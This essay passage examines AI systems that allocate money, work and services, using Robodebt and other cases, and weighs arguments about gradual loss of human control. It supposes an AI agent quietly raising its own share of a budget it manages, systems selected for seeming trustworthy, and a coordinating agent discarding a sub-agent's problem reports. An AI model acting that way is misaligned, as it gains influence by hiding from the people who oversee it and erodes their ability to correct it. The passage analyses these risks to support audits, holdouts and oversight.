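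Correcting decisions afterwards is too slow if it relies on individuals to challenge them. A tribunal case can take months and may settle only one debt, while the software raises thousands more.

Carney therefore wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He favours a proposal by Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for a body that would review individual cases and continually check that systems work as intended. He also wants the government to launch large schemes as trials that can be changed, and to make the finance department accept that the savings might shrink.

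Carney's point about secrecy is strongest for budget measures and applies much less to a hospital's rosters or a city's pipes. Amsterdam managed to consult people, test its system and then stop. Most systems that decide who gets what are probably closer to these cases than to Robodebt, so prevention deserves more credit for them than Carney gives it for welfare savings measures.

His idea of a trial would also work better with a holdout. In Robodebt's case, the department could have sent 1% of cases, about 200 a week, to compliance officers working in the old way, who had previously handled nearly 400 a week. Comparing 800 such cases with the automated debts would have shown a large discrepancy by the end of the first month, even if the government had launched the scheme without notice.

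A regulator would still depend on political will. Robodebt already had an Ombudsman, whom an official misled, and the government would appoint and fund any new regulator. The commissioner wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on "the will of the government of the day", and the government agreed in its response. A regulator that could draw its own random sample directly from the database would at least be harder to mislead.

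### Whether rankings are easier to audit than agents

One could object that allocations are easier to audit than actions. An agent may take thousands of steps, many of them in free text, while an allocation system records a number for every case in a table. An auditor can copy the table, change a weight and see within minutes how the allocations would have changed. Researchers did something close to this with the hospital model and found a bias that had affected care for years.

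The objection is correct when the auditor has the data, a baseline and the power to act. The tax researchers had the data and a baseline, and the IRS could act on what they found. Often at least one of the three is missing. New York's labour department refused to give the state's auditors the data behind its claims about fraud. The water company has no baseline if its engineers stopped drawing up their own list. In the aged care case, the Ombudsman could examine the system but not change it.

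People can often judge an agent's action without a comparison group. If an agent deletes a customer database, something has clearly gone wrong. To judge a list of 200 pipes, an auditor has to build a comparison, and the best time to plan it is before the old method disappears.

The table may also be incomplete. It has a row for each supplier that bid, but none for suppliers the agent found online and rejected or never found at all. The agent's log is useful here because it may be the only record of the firms the agent considered. A buyer who keeps that log and occasionally has a person search for suppliers independently can count how many suitable firms the agent missed.

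## Whether allocation can lead to a loss of human control

A buyer who finds that an AI agent keeps missing good suppliers can go back to searching by hand. Some researchers worry that society could gradually lose the option of going back to human decisions as AI takes over more of the choices about who gets what. Others expect institutions to absorb AI much as they absorbed earlier technologies.

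### The argument in premises

Applied to allocation, the worry rests on four premises and a conclusion.

1. Allocation largely decides who has money, work and access to services.
2. AI will come to do most of the allocating.
3. As it does, people will become less able to correct it.
4. What the systems pursue will depart from what people want.
5. People will therefore lose control over how society divides its resources, and won't be able to get it back.

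Premise 1 is mostly right, but an allocation system usually divides an amount that somebody else has set. For example, a parliament decides how much to spend on home care before software ranks the applicants.

Premise 2 is a forecast. Most entries in the US federal inventory don't appear to allocate anything. The usual reason to expect AI to allocate more is competition, since a company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one whose managers don't. A benefits office has no competitors, but the promise of savings can be reason enough to automate, as it was with Robodebt. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. This could make the change hard to see, because a caseworker who accepts an assistant's suggestions all day would still count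 as a human decision-maker.

Good evidence supports premise 3 within single organisations. Australia's aged care assessors can't change someone's level of home support, and colleges generally can't alter the models they buy. But courts, journalists and legislators outside these organisations could still intervene.

Premise 4 is true of many systems some of the time. The hospital model that used cost as a proxy for illness is an example. But a fault doesn't threaten human control if people can find and fix it, and the model's manufacturer removed most of the bias after researchers found it.

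Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. Robodebt met them within its own field, though it used simple software rather than AI, and a minister still ended income averaging with an announcement. The missing condition comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. By this standard, people need institutions through which they can challenge decisions and change objectives, but they don't need to supervise every decision. A program could choose the water company's pipes forever without a loss of control, as long as someone could still replace the program.

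So the argument also needs the premise that correction will fail permanently and in most institutions at once. If someone gives this premise and premises 2 to 4 an 80% chance each, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 41% chance of being true. At 50% each, it has about a 6% chance. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the risk.

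People may also mean different things by "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the debate as divided and sets out three kinds of disempowerment from earlier work by Bales. In domination, AI actively exercises power over people. In incapacitation, it undermines their power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, it plays the key role in determining humanity's future. Allocation fits incapacitation and disenfranchisement better than domination, because an AI's ranking can leave someone without work or care even if the AI never threatens them.

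### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the gradual disempowerment hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The paper argues that these institutions have also served people because they depended on people.

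A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If it recruits its soldiers and police from the population, it can't treat people too badly, and officials can refuse an order. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so companies need people as both workers and customers.

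If AI does the work instead, institutions will need people less, and the deliberate controls will weaken too. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for rules that favour it. This could happen without any AI having bad intentions, since each system could follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want.

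Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The historical claim is plausible but hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on human work. Their closest evidence comes from rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since many democracies support them generously although they no longer work, probably in part because they vote. But those democracies still need other people's labour, so they don't show whether votes would protect people in a society that didn't.

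The paper's argument is mostly about labour, and little of it directly concerns allocation. It predicts that AI will take on more decisions about hiring, investment and choice of suppliers, and will eventually make them faster and better than people do. It also suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI spends without supervision.

AI can take over either labour or allocation without taking over the other. A shop might let software assign every shift but still need its workers, who could strike over the roster. Or AI might do nearly all the work while an elected parliament divides the proceeds. People would be in a much weaker position if they lost both their jobs and their say over allocation.

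A common remedy for lost wages could bring that about. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the software that determines entitlement would control most of what a household lives on. The government would also no longer depend on that household's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to protect them from the economy just as the state had less reason to listen to them. Households would then find it much harder to get by while contesting an error like Robodebt's.

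### Christiano's account

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals it can measure than goals it can't. For example, reported crime is easier to reduce than actual crime, and police could eventually meet their targets by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures.

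Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and choose better proxies. As the systems grow more complicated, people will need AI to fix the problems too, and that AI will also pursue something measurable. Everyone may never agree at any one moment that people have lost control, because people really will be getting richer for a time and much of what happens will resemble ordinary lobbying or mismanagement.

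The hospital model and Robodebt fit the early stage of this scenario, because people could still understand the fault once they looked for it. The later stage, in which people can't understand the repairs either, remains a prediction.

Christiano's account assumes that developers fail to make AI try to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeed, so progress on this would do more to solve the problem Christiano describes than the one they describe.

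In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the change. He imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees could stop them from going back. That scenario would satisfy the missing premise, but it is very different from a city buying scheduling software. Indiana kept a contractor after firing IBM because going back was inconvenient, not because anyone was stopping it by force.

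### Drift without intent

In the simplest route to a loss of control, no one intends harm. Suppose that each year an extra 1% of a government's budget goes to purposes its citizens don't want, because the AI allocating it relies on slightly wrong proxies for what they do want. Auditors, courts and voters find and correct some of the misdirected spending. If d is the share newly misdirected each year (here 1%) and c is the fraction of existing errors that people correct each year, the total misdirected share eventually settles at d ÷ c.

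| Errors corrected each year | Share of the budget eventually misdirected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |

Slow drift does little harm while people can correct it, so the main question is whether correction will keep working. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that it will collapse. In the paper's scenario, institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and drop it. People then lose the skill to judge decisions, and eventually can't contest them. Existing cases give some support to each step, but the paper describes a speculative future around 2049.

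Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas past technologies provoked conflict, and people changed how they used them. In the example, c would rise as the harm grew.

Australia's aged care dispute supports Jedlička's argument, since many people challenged their results and the Senate voted to restore overrides. But those people could see what they had been given. Resistance should work much less well against hidden losses, such as being left off a shortlist.

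*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority. It also says that gradual disempowerment needs a formal definition. Without one, researchers will struggle to tell whether c is rising or falling.

### A leader who changes the software

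In the second route, the software does exactly what someone wants. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders described this route in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (February 2025), when Elon Musk's DOGE was reportedly planning to replace federal staff with AI. They compare the civil service to ballast because a president's orders have little effect until a great many officials change what they do, and most of those officials will stay in government after the president leaves.

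Firing and replacing tens of thousands of officials is a huge task, and software removes the delay it causes. Schneier and Sanders warn that a leader could redirect an automated welfare programme to favour one group "with a single prompt change". A leader could just as easily make a regulator's software scrutinise a particular company more or less closely.

An unlawful policy is more likely to meet resistance if it needs many officials to carry it out. As a rough illustration, if it needs 100 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or alerting a journalist, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. If it needs only five people to change the software, the chance is 23%. Objecting may not be enough to stop a policy, as Colleen Taylor found when she raised concerns about Robodebt, but a policy is even less likely to stop if nobody objects.

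Schneier and Sanders accept that the same speed could let a newly elected government carry out its voters' wishes sooner, and officials sometimes obstruct lawful policies. The next government could also change the instructions back, so this route is reversible unless the leader uses allocations to stay in office, for instance by sending inspectors to companies that fund the opposition.

AI is also unlikely to carry out orders so faithfully. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticise the idea that a bureaucracy just passes a leader's orders down, losing accuracy along the way. Officials at every level have to balance goals that nobody can measure on one scale, such as helping the unemployed now and reviving the economy later. An optimiser can't choose that balance for them, because someone must first decide how much each goal counts.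 Officials will also learn to write documents that make them look good to the leader's AI, much as Chinese provincial officials already use economic statistics to make themselves look good.

This is a good reason to doubt that a leader could run a whole government from one prompt, but a less convincing reason to doubt that a leader could run a single benefit that way. The benefit's rules are already in software, and cutting one region's payments doesn't require subtle balancing. A crude instruction could do a lot of damage even if the system carried it out badly.

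*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence* (Schneier and Sanders, December 2025) describes a new programme in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, which pays companies that use AI to reject requests for treatment deemed wasteful. Schneier and Sanders point out that the same technology could also be used to approve necessary treatment faster. Because officials chose the objective, Schneier and Sanders say that people are already governed *with* AI but won't be fully governed *by* it anytime soon.

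Under this route, most people could lose control while a few gain it. A leader who no longer needs officials, soldiers or taxpayers has less reason to give power back. This danger differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, although the two could combine.

### An AI that favours itself

The third route is the second half of Christiano's account. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. Some of these systems might seek influence, either for its own sake or as a means to some other goal. They would also perform well, because systems that do good work are given more of it. Choosing the systems that seem most trustworthy could then select for those that are best at seeming trustworthy.

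Christiano doesn't know how often AI systems would seek influence. Many different goals could lead a system to do so, which makes it more likely. But developers change systems gradually, so a system might learn to do what they want before it could plan a way to gain influence.

Allocating resources could let an AI gain influence without taking visible actions. An agent that manages a company's software budget might spend 10% of it on itself. If it increased that share by a tenth each year, the first increase would be a single percentage point, which is easy to justify. Its share would reach 26% after ten years and 67% after twenty. The agent would never exceed its permissions, because its job is to divide the budget.

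There is no evidence that any of the well-documented systems in welfare, staffing, procurement or maintenance has tilted allocations to increase its own influence. This is only mildly reassuring, since most of them were fixed rules or simple models that couldn't have had such an aim. Language models' preference for AI-written text isn't evidence of that aim either.

It is also unclear how an AI that favours itself would keep control once people noticed, since a company can cancel the agent's contract. In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader objected that a news article had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. The reader thought Christiano's scenarios implied that AI systems would eventually control military force that people couldn't defeat.

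Christiano describes how control could fail without an obvious disaster. As armies, police forces and government offices become more automated, leaders may one day give an order and find that it has no effect, even though they still have formal authority. Allocation could contribute by directing money and responsibility to these systems, but it probably wouldn't be enough without control over force, or a dependence so deep that switching the systems off would itself be a disaster.

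### Responsibility and precedent

The people responsible for an allocation system may be unable to change it, for instance because the vendor forbids changes. A critic could argue that if a system has no goals of its own, its influence belongs to the designers and officials who chose its objective. That is the natural reading of Robodebt, and it is right about who deserves the blame, but it doesn't show that those people can still change the system. An organisation can test how much control it has lost by asking who could change the objective and how long it would take.

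Impersonal systems are also not new. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as the latest in a line of "social technologies" that includes markets and bureaucracies. In their view, these too lack intentions and represent people's lives in simplified forms that create winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades. The owners of grain elevators could profit at the farmers' expense by mixing good grain with worse until it only just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers resented this but had trouble organising against a system that looked technical.

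The grain example shows how old the problem is, but it also supports Kulveit and colleagues' point about dependence. The elevators depended on farmers for grain and on workers to run them. A fully automated administration could be the first that didn't need the cooperation of staff or of the people it governs. The history of bureaucracy can't settle whether that will happen.

The record of exposed systems is more encouraging. Governments ended Robodebt and have withdrawn dozens of other systems. Nobody knows how many faulty ones remain hidden, but these cases show that people can shut down a system even when its owners want to keep it, as long as courts, journalists and parliaments function. The risk of losing control depends on whether those institutions also come to rely on AI that they can't check.

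Christiano adds that if people keep stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for something worse.

### The case for slow absorption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against expecting a loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI's effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Electricity took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

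Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns allocation. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since complicated models are hard to test. One commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

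That example supports both sides, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone discovered the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system must prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Robodebt and Australia's aged care algorithm both went into full use without that step. Adoption can also be quick. The language-model tool that flagged Veterans Affairs contracts had a first version within two days. It wouldn't have belonged on Narayanan and Kapoor's list because it judged contracts rather than people, but the decisions were consequential.

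Like their opponents, they expect human approval either to become a formality or to lose out to systems that don't require it. They prefer regular audits, continuous monitoring, limits on what a system can access and automatic shut-offs. Of these, audits would help most with allocation, because a harmful ranking can stay within every limit.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said their view didn't depend on AI's capabilities levelling off. They argued that benefits and harms arise when organisations deploy AI, which gives people many chances to shape the results even if the technology advances quickly. This position is stronger than one that assumes slow progress, because rapid progress alone doesn't refute it.

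But slow change can still be irreversible, and gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power and help authoritarian governments. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they don't claim to predict beyond the next few decades.

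The two camps are closer on policy than on forecasts. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with researchers who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. According to an abstract, they agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems autonomously. This principle might not cover a benefits agency's ranking software, particularly if an official signs the results.

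### Whether the risk is underrated

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that two other dangers had motivated most work on existential risk from AI: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and autonomous systems that seize power abruptly. The careers charity 80,000 Hours classes its profile *Gradual disempowerment* as "exploratory" and thinks more people should study the problem. Both judgments are informed impressions, not counts of papers or money.

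Economists, lawyers and statisticians have studied allocation for years, including biased scores and wrongful debts, but mostly as a question of fairness and accuracy. Researchers who worry about permanent loss of control write more about labour, persuasion and rogue agents than about allocation. Few people connect the two subjects, and the link between them seems more neglected than either subject alone.

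Whether allocation deserves as much attention as agents depends on how likely it is to lead to a loss of human control, and estimates vary widely. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain and lists several reasons for doubt, including that capable, well-behaved AI might help people solve the problem and that disempowerment might stop well short of catastrophe. There might also be no good solution, in which case more attention would achieve little.

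An agent that destroys data or attacks a power grid can do irreversible harm in minutes, whereas people can usually still change a ranking a year later. That is a good reason to spend more on monitoring agents than on monitoring allocation systems. But holdouts and outcome audits cost little, improve ordinary services and preserve people's ability to correct a system, which matters most for keeping control. They are worth using even for someone who thinks the chance of permanent disempowerment is close to zero.

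Acting and allocating are also becoming harder to tell apart, because agents now assign work to other agents. An agent that has to assess 2,000 grant applications might divide them among 20 others, choosing which agent gets the difficult cases, how much computing time each receives and whose findings to discard. A log can record each instruction as an action, but together the instructions form an allocation. Someone reading them one at a time might never notice if the coordinating agent nearly always discarded the findings of the one agent that reported problems.

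Human staff could complain, go to a journalist or leave. An organisation that replaces them with agents has to build a substitute for these checks. It could assign a random share of cases without the coordinating agent and have a person read some of the discarded findings.
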